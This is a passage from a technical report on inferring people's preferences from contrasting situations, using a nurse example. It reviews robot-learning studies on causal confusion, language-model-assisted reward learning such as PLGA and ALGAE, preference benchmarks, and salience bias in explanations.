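A **constructed pair** is two versions of a case that differ in one chosen feature. For example, someone writes a short case about a patient, adds the question "How long have I got?" to a second version, and asks a nurse to respond to both. Such pairs take little work to make, the exercise is easy to repeat, and only one feature of the text differs. But the nurse is saying what they would do, without a dying patient in the room. Readers also fill in details that the text leaves out. If the second version changes the patient's age from 30 to 85, the nurse may also imagine poor hearing or a shorter life ahead, in which case the two situations differ in more than age.

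| Pair | Example | Cost | Realism | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | The young patient and the old patient | Almost none | Real behavior | The other differences |
| Matched | Two old patients at the end of a shift, daughters present, only one of whom asked | Possibly hundreds of records | Real behavior | Anything nobody recorded |
| Constructed | One written case, with and without the question | Minutes per pair | Stated behavior | Details the reader imagines |

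Robots allow something in between, where we arrange how a real situation starts and then watch what the person does. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses such changes to the starting state to separate what influences an expert's actions from what merely accompanies them, without asking the expert anything. In a home, we could replace the drill on the floor with a shirt, but we can't change a grim prognosis this way.

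For the nurse, it probably makes most sense to start with the possible explanations from the natural pair, narrow them down with written cases, and then look for a few matched patients to check that the nurse acts as the written answers suggest.

One-feature pairs can also mislead by showing no difference. Under the earlier two-condition rule (the patient asks *and* no relative is in the room), changing only whether the old patient asked would make asking look irrelevant. It is safer to change one feature at a time starting from each of the two original cases. With six features, that takes the two original cases and 12 altered ones, compared with 64 for every combination.

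### What systems learn when features vary together

Comparing ten patients who asked with ten who didn't doesn't help much if those who asked were also young and alone. Machine learning offers the clearest evidence of this problem because the researchers know which feature actually matters.

In imitation learning, a system learns to copy an expert's actions from recordings. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) identified this failure there and named it *causal confusion* in their paper *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*. Their example is a system that learns to drive from camera images showing the dashboard, where a light comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light coincides almost perfectly with braking, so the system learns to brake when the light is on. On the road it fails to brake for a pedestrian, because the light comes on only after the brake is applied. A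 system trained without seeing the dashboard does better.

To test this, de Haan and colleagues added a clue of the same kind to five simulated control tasks and games. In the video game *Pong*, for example, they printed the player's previous action on the screen as a number. Systems trained with the clue matched the expert's recorded moves very closely, and in *Pong* more closely than systems trained without it. But they scored lower when they played for themselves. The same thing happened in earlier driving experiments that de Haan and colleagues cite. Systems that received the car's recent path predicted the human driver better but covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4).

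This is still a problem. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists recent cases in robotics, including robots that tie their actions to the camera angle and ignore the instruction, and notes that each case has so far needed its own fix. It also mentions a dispute about the cause. At least one earlier paper rejected causal confusion as the explanation and blamed feedback, in which a system's own actions lead it into situations the recordings don't cover.

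Learning from comparisons, where a person says which of two behaviors is better, has the same weakness. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) gave a system 52,326 simulated comparisons for each of three robot tasks. The system learned a reward function from these comparisons, and a robot then learned to maximize it.

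| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The feeding task shows how this can happen. In nearly all the recorded attempts, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The system learned that less distance *in front of* the mouth is better, counting positions behind the mouth as negative distances, when it should have learned that less distance to the mouth in any direction is better. The two rules give matching scores for nearly everything in the data. But the learned rule gives a higher score to a spoon behind the person's head than to one at the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon there.

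High accuracy on the test comparisons did not reveal the problem because they came from the same kind of recordings. Similarly, an explanation of a contrast pair may predict the nurse's behavior with many more patients and still name the wrong feature, if those patients come from a ward where the same features occur together. Chance differences in behavior add to the problem. When Tien and colleagues made the simulated users choose less consistently, accuracy on new comparisons stayed high, but the robots did much worse.

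Two features can be hard to tell apart even if they don't match perfectly. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) studied comparisons between chatbot answers in which they knew exactly how much truthfulness and instruction-following counted. They varied the correlation between the two from 0 to 0.9 in the training data, then tested on answers where one tended to be high when the other was low. Accuracy fell from 64.5% to 57.8%, while guessing would give 50%. The correlation is 0.63 in the large public dataset the answers came from.

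### Pairs that break the tie

More pairs of the same kind do little to fix this. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user always preferred the robot arm to handle the larger of two cubes. In each training task, the larger cube was always the same color. The researchers then swapped the colors. When the system learned from images, its accuracy at predicting the user's preference fell from 83% to 17% on the picking task and from 100% to 5% on the pulling task. Scores so far below 50% mean the system was mostly judging by color. In a version of the experiment without images, increasing the number of comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000 barely helped the standard method.

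Comparisons that separate the features did help. The larger cube was red in two of the four tasks and blue in the other two. When one system trained on images from all four tasks, accuracy after the color swap rose to 53% for picking and 59% for pulling. Adding only one task with the opposite color had left picking accuracy at 17%, so a single counterexample may not be enough.

The researchers also attached a reason to each comparison ("the cube is larger") and trained the system to base its preference on that reason. Accuracy with images and all four tasks then reached at least 96%. But the simulation supplied the reasons in this experiment, so they were always correct, while people's stated reasons may not be.

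The choice of comparisons matters as well as their number. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid-world tasks with misleading clues. In some, the agent carries a glass of water that stops rippling when the agent stands still. In the recordings this tends to happen at the goal, so a system can easily conclude that the aim is to keep the water calm. In others, the goal has the same position or color in 90% of training runs. Their method picks the recording whose ranking would most reduce the system's uncertainty, asks the user to place it in an ordered list of all the recordings ranked so far, and works out many comparisons from its position. On a lava-crossing task, it scored 17.7 on average, compared with 8.7 for standard training. On a door-finding task, all the methods did badly. Each method was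 run only five times, and the statistical evidence for an overall improvement is weak. Two simpler ways of choosing informative comparisons were often no better than standard training.

De Haan and colleagues chose situations more directly. With *n* features, there are 2ⁿ hypotheses about which ones influence the expert. (For six features that is 64, the earlier 63 plus the possibility that none matters.) They trained a single network that could act on any of these hypotheses, found the situations where its actions differed most across hypotheses, and asked the expert about those. In two simple control tasks, this identified the true causes with far fewer questions than a standard method of consulting the expert. It didn't work in the Atari games. Trying out the hypotheses and seeing which scored well did better there, but we can't do that with a nurse's values because there is no score to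 look up.

For the nurse too, the best next case is one where the remaining explanations predict different responses. Suppose that exactly one of the six features is responsible. We can write a case in which the patient asked, is alone and is young, but the other three features are as they were for the old patient. If the nurse speaks plainly, the cause is one of the first three features; otherwise it is one of the other three. Three cases chosen this way are always enough to find it. If several features may act together, we need at least six cases, because a yes-or-no answer can at best halve the 63 possible combinations. Each case also needs repeating, for the reasons above, so even finding a single cause takes around 30 responses.

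### Masked IRL: ruling features out

Another option is to shrink the list of features before looking at any behavior. In *Masked IRL*, which already appeared in this report for its vague instruction "Stay away", Hwang and colleagues do this with a language model. (Despite the shared surname, this is not the team that studied the cubes.)

In the coffee-mug task, 19 numbers describe each moment, including the position and rotation of the robot's hand and the locations of the laptop, the table and the person. Simulated users care about up to five things, such as distance from the laptop or the angle of the mug. Each can count positively, count negatively or not matter, which gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 possible preferences, excluding the user who cares about nothing.

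The language model reads the instruction and marks which of the 19 numbers are relevant. During training, the system randomly changes the irrelevant numbers and pays a penalty if its reward changes as a result:

total loss = misfit to the demonstrations + λ × (change in reward when irrelevant numbers change)

The constant λ sets how much the penalty counts. Hwang and colleagues also tried the cruder method of deleting the irrelevant numbers altogether. It did poorly with the language model's markings, probably because one wrong marking permanently removes information. With the penalty, the system needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than an earlier method that used the instruction only as an additional input.

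Vague instructions require another step, which uses the shortest path between the start and end of the person's demonstration as a foil. The language model receives both the demonstration and the shortest path, and must rewrite the instruction to explain the difference. The comparison is well controlled because the start, the end and every object in the scene are the same. In the terms used earlier, it is an alternative question, because nobody took the shortest path. The foil works if a person with no unstated wishes would have taken that path. If the person just moved clumsily, the foil is spurious because there is no reason behind the detour.

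Across six simple preferences, the rewritten instructions included the right one 76.4% of the time. Of the numbers that the model marked as relevant, 53% really were when the instruction was vague, and 71% were after it was rewritten. When the instruction was clear from the start, the figure was 79%, so the model still marked some irrelevant numbers as relevant.

The shortest path is a fixed foil. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the robot's current best path, which changes as the robot learns. Suppose that a user steers around the laptop and also keeps the mug low. In the first round, the robot's path does neither, and the language model might suggest the laptop as the reason for the difference. Once the robot has learned to avoid the laptop, its best path also goes around it, and the remaining difference is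 the height of the mug. Each round removes one known difference from the next comparison. The team then moved the goal or the objects to test whether the robot had learned the right features or only ones that happened to fit the demonstrations.

### When to drop the question

If enough observations show that the nurse treats both kinds of patient alike, the question assumes a difference that doesn't exist, and we should withdraw it instead of looking for a subtler reason. If we can't repeat the observations, a single contrast can still suggest what to look into, but it is too weak to justify attributing a value to anyone.

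Sometimes the contrast is real, but the features that could explain it always occur together. On some wards, perhaps, only patients who are alone ask, because daughters ask on their parents' behalf. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that no amount of data can separate two features that always occur together, and they recommend changing features deliberately over passively collecting more choices. For example, a written case could describe an old woman who asks while her daughter sits beside her. If the nurse finds such a case too strange to answer, the result should be recorded as the combination "asked and alone", without a claim about which part matters. That may be enough for a system that only works on this ward, but a system that will also work elsewhere should treat the question as open.

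Finally, a foil may differ too much from the original situation to be worth fixing. Suppose someone asks why the nurse gives patients bad news plainly but was gentle with a nephew who failed an exam. Nearly everything differs between the two situations, including the listener, the news, the place and the nurse's role. It is quicker to choose a new foil involving another patient than to remove each difference.

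## Asking a language model what explains the difference

Once we have two situations in which a person really did act differently, we can ask a language model why, without bothering the person. The clearest procedure for this is Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction (PLGA), which Peng and colleagues built for robots whose users leave something unsaid, like the cautious user with the can and the drill.

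### Spotting a change the instruction doesn't explain

PLGA builds on the older method, in which a language model (GPT-4 in this work) chooses the state abstraction from the instruction alone. A program first turns the camera image into a list of objects and their colors. The model picks what to keep from that list, and the system blanks out the rest. For "throw away the can", the reduced image might show only the can and the bin.

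PLGA then goes through pairs of demonstrations and looks for two things at once:

distance(τ, τ′) > 0.2 and abstraction(s, ℓ) = abstraction(s′, ℓ)

Here τ and τ′ are the two paths, s and s′ are the starting scenes, and ℓ is the instruction. The paths must differ noticeably, but the reduced pictures must be the same. The detour around the drill and the straight walk across the shirt qualify because the scenes look alike once the system blanks out the drill and the shirt. Unless the person was inconsistent, something in the blanked-out part must have mattered.

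Comparing the reduced pictures does some of the matching that a good contrast pair needs. If the bin is in a different place in the second scene, the pictures differ and the pair is dropped. This is correct because the new destination already explains the new path. But the test does little to rule out chance. The threshold of 0.2 filters out small variations, but a large detour passes whether the person took it once for no reason or always takes it. This hardly mattered in these experiments because the simulated users were consistent. It would matter with a nurse, and we would want the repeated observations first.

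### What the model gets to see

For each pair that passes, PLGA gives the language model three lists: the features both scenes share, those found only in the first scene, and those found only in the second. The model is also told that the user took different trajectories, and it must name the "most likely high-level preferences to have caused the difference". It must give a short reason and a confidence score for each preference, and the scores must add up to 1.

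The same prompt for the nurse would contain roughly this:

- Both situations: a grim prognosis, the same nurse
- First only: patient asked, alone, young, morning
- Second only: patient did not ask, daughter present, old, end of shift
- The nurse acted differently in the two situations

The question leaves out which patient got the plain answer. The robot version has the same gap, because the prompt states that the paths differed but not how. A user who swerved around the shirt and walked straight past the drill would produce the same prompt as the cautious user. GPT-4 would presumably suggest "avoid electronics" for both and be wrong about one.

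Peng and colleagues acknowledge that they don't use this information. They leave it out because software struggles to describe movements in words, and narrating every demonstration would burden users. Still, this prompt doesn't name the two behaviors, as a two-situation question does. The model is therefore answering the easier question of what sort of difference between two such scenes people usually care about. For common preferences, the two questions have the same answer.

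The prompt also assumes that a preference explains the difference. It doesn't offer "no preference was involved" as an answer, and since the scores have to add up to 1, the model must divide all of its confidence among preferences. One more line in the prompt would fix that. In the formal description of PLGA, the model also receives the instruction, but the prompt printed in the paper's appendix omits it. If the experiments used that prompt, GPT-4 had to suggest preferences without being told what the user was trying to do.

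### When the robot should ask the person

The confidence scores determine whether PLGA trusts the model or asks the user. It computes their entropy, a measure of how spread out they are:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

The entropy H is zero when one explanation has all the confidence and highest when every explanation has an equal share. If H is below 1.0, PLGA adopts the top-scoring explanation; otherwise, it asks the human.

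Suppose the model gives "avoid electronics" 0.7, "avoid hard objects" 0.2 and "avoid expensive objects" 0.1. With natural logarithms, which measure entropy in nats, we get

H = 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.2 × 1.609 + 0.1 × 2.303 ≈ 0.80

so the robot goes ahead and avoids electronics. With base-2 logarithms, which measure it in bits, the same scores give 1.16 and the robot asks the user. The paper doesn't state which logarithm it uses, so we can't tell what this robot would do.

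| Confidence scores | Nats | Bits | Asks at 1.0 nat? | Asks at 1.0 bit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.47 | No | No |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.00 | No | Yes |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.80 | 1.16 | No | Yes |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 1.09 | 1.57 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.6 and four at 0.1 | 1.23 | 1.77 | Yes | Yes |

With natural logarithms, the robot never asks when the model offers only two explanations, even if they are tied. It does ask in the last row, where one explanation is six times as likely as any other, because a long list raises the entropy even when there is a clear favorite. The entropy also depends on how the model words its explanations. If the model splits the 0.7 evenly between "avoid electronics" and "keep away from devices", the entropy rises from 0.80 to 1.29 nats, and the robot asks the user to choose between two names for the same thing.

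The team set the entropy threshold by comparing the nine tasks in their main simulations with three that depended on personal taste, such as picking up the user's favorite food. Entropy was higher for the personal tasks (p = 0.005), and a threshold of 1.0 separated the two groups well enough. That threshold could easily be wrong for a different model or prompt. Choosing correctly when to ask matters because, in a small user study, the robot did better with people's own answers than with the model's best guess.

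### Turning the preference into behavior

Once PLGA has a preference, it returns to the reduced picture and has the language model choose the relevant features again, this time with "avoid electronics" next to the instruction. The model answers one yes-or-no question about each kind of object and each color or texture. The simulations had up to 48 kinds of object and 17 colors or textures, so one picture could take 65 questions. The robot then learns by imitating the demonstrations, using the new pictures.

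This lets a robot that has only seen a user avoid a drill also avoid a laptop. In the simulations, the reduced picture marks the relevant parts of the image and blanks out the rest, so a laptop and a drill both appear as marked patches.

The demonstrations used for imitation also contain the information that the prompt left out, but it comes too late to help. For the user who avoids shirts and ignores drills, the model suggests "avoid electronics", so the system marks the drill and blanks out the shirt. The demonstrations then appear to show the user walking straight past a marked object and taking a detour around empty floor. A robot that copied them faithfully would take a detour whenever the floor looked clear.

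### The simulations and the robot trial

Peng and colleagues tested PLGA on a simulated robot arm with three kinds of task and three hidden preferences for each.

| Task | Hidden preferences |
|---|---|
| Pick something up | A ripe tomato, a container suitable for food, a dry cereal bowl |
| Put something down | On something that isn't electronic, on something stable, in a container for the right contents |
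| Sweep something | Allowing for hot objects, sharp objects, or surfaces that can be swept |

For each preference, a program generated 20 demonstrations, ten with the relevant feature present and ten without. For example, the arm swept food around a hot stove ten times and straight across a cold one ten times. The training scenes covered only some of the cases where a preference applied, while the test scenes covered all of them.

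PLGA tended to do better than the older method and imitation from raw images, but the gains were statistically significant on only four of the nine tasks. If the nine tests were independent and PLGA had no real advantage, the chance of four or more significant results would be less than one in a thousand. So PLGA probably helps on some tasks, but results on the others varied too much to tell whether it helps there.

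These success rates are for the whole system and don't measure how often GPT-4 named the right preference. The choice of users is a bigger problem. The researchers wrote the preferences themselves, assumed that people generally share them, and picked them to show what a language model's general knowledge can supply. No simulated user has an unusual combination of preferences, such as caring about rugs but not hot stoves. A model can therefore do well by guessing what most people want, and leaving out how the behavior changed barely lowers the success rate.

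The team also tried PLGA on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. After a person steered it around a drill and across a shirt, it walked around a laptop and across a pair of pants. In a second task, the hidden preference was to use the recycling bin when there was one and the trash otherwise. The robot learned this from demonstrations with a can and applied it to a water bottle. It completed both tasks consistently, according to the paper, and most failures happened because the software that describes the image mislabeled an object. The paper gives no success rates and doesn't compare PLGA with other methods on Spot, so the trial mainly shows that the steps work together on a real robot.

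### ALGAE: comparing the person with the robot

Peng and colleagues gave the language model much more information in ALGAE. Their system uses the robot's current best path as the foil, so it asks an alternative question. The prompt contains the user's path and the robot's path in full. For a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, each path is a table of 21 moments with 97 numbers per moment, and the prompt labels one path correct and the other incorrect.

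The user has probably never thought of the robot's path, which would make it a strange foil to ask the user about. It suits the model's job, though. A feature that explains why the user took one path and the robot would take the other is likely to be something the user cares about that is missing from the robot's reward function. ALGAE uses a simple kind of reward function, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. It improves this function in a loop:

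1. Find the path that scores highest under the current reward function.
2. Show the language model this path and the user's, and ask for one new feature that explains the difference.
3. Have the model write code that calculates the feature from the robot's positions.
4. Refit the weights to the user's demonstrations, with the same model of a noisy chooser as before.
5. Find the new best path. Stop if it is close enough to the user's, and otherwise start again.

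Suppose the robot so far cares only about length, with a weight of −1. Its best path has length 20 and the user's has length 24. The language model suggests closeness to the laptop, and its code gives the robot's path a 6 and the user's path a 1. If the new feature has weight *w*, then

robot's path: −20 + 6*w*

user's path: −24 + *w*

and the user's path wins if *w* is below −0.8. Refitting can find such a weight, and the robot's next path will bend away from the laptop.

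If the model had suggested a feature that scores the same on both paths, the robot's path would still be ahead by 4, whatever the feature's weight. So refitting works a little like Lipton's Difference Condition, because it catches features that don't differ between the paths. It is worse at catching features that differ by accident. If the detour also passed nearer to a window, a reward for being near the window might reproduce the detour well enough to end the loop.

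The team's tests with a moved goal or object can expose this kind of mistake. GPT-4o suggested the features. In one comparison method, the model was given a description of the task, but not the two paths, and listed any features that might matter. The system then fitted the weights. In another, the model chose the weights too. A score of 1 means the robot chose the best available path for the user, and 0 means it chose the worst.

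| Preference | What moved | ALGAE | Model lists features | Model also sets weights | Random path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the mug away from the laptop | Goal | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Keep the mug away from the laptop | Laptop | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| Keep the mug upright | Goal | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| Keep the mug away from the person | Goal | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
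| Keep the mug away from the person | Person | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.38 |

ALGAE has a large advantage on the laptop task. On the task with the person, it ties with one method when the person moves and falls 0.01 behind when the goal moves, although the paper's text describes it as ahead on every feature. Each result comes from only three runs, so a difference of 0.01 is not meaningful. A reward function learned from all 97 numbers, without a language model, scored 0.40 on the laptop task with a new goal, barely better than a random path.

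Peng and colleagues found that the models suggested many irrelevant features when they weren't shown the paths. Given only that a robot is carrying coffee past a person and a laptop, a model can list a dozen sensible concerns, most of which don't apply to this user. Comparing the paths shortens that list. A trial on Spot supports this. In a cluttered room with a watering can, a rag and a textbook, the method without a comparison included the robot's distance to every object, and ALGAE's lead was larger than in the simulations.

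The results also depend on a shortcut in step 5. The team decided whether the robot's path was close enough to the user's by comparing the two on the features that mattered to the simulated user, which the robot isn't supposed to know. This test makes an accidental feature much less likely to end the loop, so the scores are probably higher than a real user would see. The team suggests that in practice a person could judge whether the robot is behaving as they want. The team also notes that ALGAE works only when the user's wishes agree with what the language model already expects.

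Masked IRL, by Hwang and colleagues, borrows the idea of a comparison path to clarify vague instructions. The researchers had GPT-5 rewrite the instructions in five separate rounds. They also relied on known correct answers, which they used to pick the most accurate round for training the robot. GPT-5 usually gave a single reading, with an average of 1.12 suggestions per instruction. The rewriting slightly reduced the share of relevant features that the system caught, from 91% to 88%.

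A person who is already supervising the robot can supply a better foil. In *QuickLAP* (2025), a semi-autonomous agent proposes a path, and the person changes it and says something about why. The system then weighs possible preferences θ like this:

P(θ | correction, plan, words) ∝ P(correction | plan, θ) × P(words | correction, plan, θ) × P(θ)

A preference gains support if it makes both the person's correction and their words likely. The foil here is the agent's plan. The person has rejected that plan, so there is no need to guess whether they had it in mind.

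### How much does the comparison add?

ALGAE differs from competing methods in several ways at once, so its results don't show how much the comparison itself contributes. In *PREDICT*, Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2024) investigated this by testing the components of a similar system.

PREDICT starts with an example of something the user did, such as writing an email. An AI agent attempts the same task using the preferences the system has inferred so far. If the results differ, GPT-4o revises the preferences to explain the difference and the agent tries again, up to three times. The system also splits compound preferences into parts, so "write as if the events could happen, with emojis" becomes one preference about conditional phrasing and another about emojis. Finally, GPT-4o scores each part against several of the user's examples, from −2 (strongly contradicts) to +2 (strongly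 confirms), and the system drops any part that averages below 0.25.

The researchers tested this on a small grid world where users like and dislike certain shapes and colors, and on writing summaries and emails. They put the results on a scale where 0 is an agent that knows nothing about the user and 100 is one that has the user's true preferences. These are the average gains from each part of the loop:

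| What the system does | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Compares the user's example with one attempt by the agent | 0.8 |
| Revises its explanation up to three times | 4.3 |
| Makes a new attempt after each revision | 3.9 |
| All three together | 9.0 |

The paper gives the first figure as 2.3, but that appears to be the sum over the three tasks, not the average. In the paper's table of results, the comparison added 7.6 points on summaries and subtracted 2.8 in the grid world and 2.4 on emails. Both losses are well within the variation between runs.

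A single comparison helped very little here, and most of the benefit came from checking an explanation by acting on it and comparing again. One possible reason is that GPT-4o can already predict what an ordinary email looks like, so using one as a foil adds almost no information. The second and third foils are more informative because they include what the system has learned so far. ALGAE's new path in each round works the same way.

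Checking preferences against several examples added between 1.6 and 7.0 points, depending on the task. Splitting the preferences up had no clear effect on writing quality but made the results more consistent.

PREDICT was still far from recovering every preference. In the grid world, each user has four preferences (one liked and one disliked shape, and the same for color), and the overlap between true and inferred preferences averaged 0.49. A system that found three of the four and added two wrong ones would score about the same. On the writing tasks, showing the model the user's past writing worked as well as PREDICT for emails and better for summaries, and combining past writing with inferred preferences worked best. Some preferences are hard to put into words. When asked to describe a user who writes in the style of a tweet, PREDICT tended to produce several partial descriptions, such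 as using hashtags and adding emojis.

GPT-4o also simulated the users in the writing tasks. A model may explain its own writing more easily than a person's, and the researchers say a full trial with people is still needed.

### What newer models can do

Xu, Yang and colleagues built a test with 290 household preferences in *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) and updated it in 2026 with newer models. A model gets three demonstrations from different tasks and scenes, then a vague instruction such as "prepare an apple" in a new scene, and must identify which preference applies. The demonstrations contain several patterns at once, and nobody points out a contrast. The main experiments cover 215 of the preferences, of which 135 are about how to handle things or where to put them and 80 are about the order in which to do things.

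The researchers also ran the test without the demonstrations, which shows how much a model can guess from the instruction and the scene alone. GPT-5.5 received written logs of every object and action, and Gemini 3.1 Pro received video.

| | With demonstrations | Without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, handling and placement | 92% | 82% |
| GPT-5.5, order | 78% | 19% |
| GPT-5.5, overall | 85% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, handling and placement | 63% | 32% |
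| Gemini 3.1 Pro, order | 52% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, overall | 58% | 23% |

GPT-5.5 gets 92% on handling and placement preferences, but it gets 82% without watching the user do anything. Most of those preferences are things a reasonable person would guess, such as putting perishables in the fridge. The preferences about order are a better test of inference because common sense gives little help with them, and the demonstrations raise GPT-5.5's accuracy there by 59 percentage points. The same test without demonstrations would have been useful in the PLGA experiments, where the preferences were also typical.

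Acting on a preference is much easier than inferring it, at least for preferences about handling and placement. The researchers counted how many steps they would have to add, remove or replace to turn a model's plan into the correct one, which averaged about 16 steps. GPT-5.5's plans needed 6.1 changes when it planned directly from the demonstrations, 2.4 when it first had to state the preference in words, and 0.1 when the researchers supplied the right preference. For preferences about order, where plans averaged about 36 steps, the plans still needed 9.8 changes even with the right preference, so planning itself was also difficult.

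Stating the preference in words before planning helped in both cases. Moving to an unfamiliar room lowered GPT-5.5's accuracy on order from 87% to 78%, and Gemini's from 68% to 52%. Xu and colleagues think the models that work from video partly learn the room along with the habit.

Real people's preferences are harder to infer than those of simulated people. For *JARVIS-Bench*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected four to six weeks of daily logs from 42 volunteers, covering topics such as food, work, shopping and entertainment. Each volunteer also answered 100 multiple-choice questions about their preferences, and 54 language models tried to predict the answers. Each question had four options, so random guessing would get 25% right.

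| What the models saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 34.8% (average) |
| The full log | 47.2% (average) |
| The full log | 55.0% (best model) |
| The log, a personal profile and hints drawn from the survey | 73.2% (best model, GPT-6 Astra) |

The last figure is weak evidence of how well models infer preferences from behavior, because the hints come from the answers that the models are trying to predict. The figures for the log are also somewhat inflated, because a language model wrote about half of the events in each log, partly to plant clues to the person's preferences. When Zhang and colleagues removed these synthetic events, the accuracy of four representative models fell by 2 to 11 percentage points.

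But probably no model could score 100%. The researchers treat each person's survey answers as the truth, and the kidney studies showed that people don't always give the same answer when asked the same question twice.

The models did worst on questions that cut across several areas of life and comparatively well on questions about work and study. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to find values this way, since a value is supposed to show up across many kinds of situation. Newer models usually did better, but Claude Opus 4.8 scored 59.9% with all the hints, while the older Opus 4.5 scored 64.5%.

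### Letting the model describe and the data decide

In all of these systems, the language model makes the leap from behavior to explanation. Aliasghari and Nejat (2026), in *PARAssist*, give it a smaller job. Their robot contrasts the tasks that a person does alone with the tasks that the person hands over, and it wants to know what the second group has in common. The language model, GPT-5.4, rates how much each task requires of the person on 15 scales, such as strength, reaching overhead, bending down and memory. It never has to say why the person asked for help. A standard statistical method called logistic regression works that out from the ratings:

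P(hand over) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + w₁₅x₁₅))

Each *x* is a rating of 0, 1 or 2, and each *w* measures how strongly that demand is associated with asking for help. Suppose *b* is −3, the weight for reaching overhead is 3, and all the other weights are zero. The person would ask for help with about 5% of the tasks that need no reaching and 95% of those that need a lot.

The researchers set up three scenarios in which the user handed over tasks that involved reaching up, bending down or lifting something heavy. The user then made a vague request, "help me with the laundry". For each possible task, the robot multiplied a score for how well the task suited the situation by a score for how likely this user was to want help with it. It then suggested the two highest-scoring tasks. At least one suggestion both helped with the laundry and involved the same physical demand as the tasks the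 user had handed over in 9 of 10 trials for reaching and in all 10 trials each for bending and lifting.

Without the score for the user's preferences, neither suggestion involved the right demand in 7 of the 10 reaching trials and 6 of the 10 lifting trials, so the contrast clearly contributed something in those scenarios. The result for bending is less convincing, because a sock was lying on the floor in plain view, and a robot might offer to pick it up for anyone.

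A system for the nurse could work in a similar way. The language model would read notes from, say, 40 conversations and record features such as whether the patient asked and who else was there. A regression would then estimate which features went with plain speech. Unlike PLGA's prompt, this method would use the information about which patients got the plain answer. It would still need conversations in which the features varied separately, and somebody would have to choose the list of features beforehand. If the nurse's reason isn't on the list, the regression will instead pick out whichever listed feature is most closely correlated with it.

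## How a model's assumptions shape its answer

When a contrast pair has several possible explanations, a language model chooses among them using what it learned in training about why people usually act as they do. This works well for typical people, the kind of user ALGAE depends on, but it can also lead to salience bias, where the model credits a factor that stands out or is usually cited instead of the one that made the difference.

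### The stove and the flower

Suppose a user sweeps crumbs along a kitchen counter. In one scene, a hot stove and a potted flower stand beside the straight path, and the user takes a detour. In the other scene neither is there, and the user goes straight. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each explanation once we have seen this:

P(explanation | behavior) ∝ P(behavior | explanation) × P(explanation)

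The last term is the prior, the probability we gave the explanation before looking at the behavior. The term before it is the likelihood, which measures how strongly the explanation predicts the behavior.

If the model considers only two explanations and starts at 90% for the heat and 10% for the flower, the detour won't change those probabilities, because both explanations predict it equally well. A hundred more pairs in which the stove and the flower appear together wouldn't change them either.

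This user actually has a pollen allergy and doesn't mind the stove. Two more pairs of scenes can reveal this if the scenes in each pair differ only in the flower and the user again takes a detour only when the flower is there. If each of these results is nine times as likely when the flower matters as when the heat does, each one multiplies the odds in favor of the flower by nine.

| Evidence so far | Odds, heat to flower | Probability of flower |
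|---|---|---|
| None | 9 to 1 | 10% |
| One pair where both differ | 9 to 1 | 10% |
| Plus one pair where only the flower differs | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Plus a second such pair | 1 to 9 | 90% |

A model that started at 99% for the heat would give the flower only 45% at the end of this table, and a third pair would bring it to 88%. A model that started at 100% for the heat would never change its answer. Noisy behavior also slows the change. If each result were only twice as likely when the flower matters, the model that started at 90% would need seven flower pairs instead of two.

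Starting at 90% is reasonable if nine in ten people who take this detour mind the heat. After a single pair, the model would be right for about 900 of 1,000 such users. The model is biased if its prior exaggerates how common a reason is, or if it changes its answer less than the evidence requires.

Language models may favor familiar answers. *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* applies Bayes' rule to the models themselves, which produce likely continuations of a text. When several answers fit the input, the model will favor the one more probable in general. The paper predicts the same bias even when only one answer is correct, as in decoding a simple cipher.

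### Which causes people cite

People have similar habits. Taylor and Fiske argued in 1978 that people often explain everyday events with little thought, attributing them to whatever catches their attention. Experiments on this bias vary, for example, how visually prominent one participant in a discussion is. *Personal involvement and the robustness of perceptual salience effects* notes that earlier research had found the bias even in tasks that engaged people. *Structural models for the mediation of salience effects on attribution* (1982) traced it both to striking sights attracting attention and to people drawing on stored knowledge that fits their idea of the situation. A language model reading a list of features has no scene to look at, so the use of stored knowledge is the closer parallel.

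Other researchers think people look for something abnormal when they explain an event. Hilton and Slugoski (1986), in *Knowledge-Based Causal Attribution*, proposed that people cite a condition that made a difference to the event and sets this case apart from ordinary cases.

*Cause and Norm* (Hitchcock and Knobe, 2009) discusses an experiment about a receptionist's pens. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. One morning an assistant and a professor each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants' agreement that the professor caused the problem averaged 5.2, compared with 2.8 for the assistant, even though the receptionist would have had a pen if either of them had not taken one.

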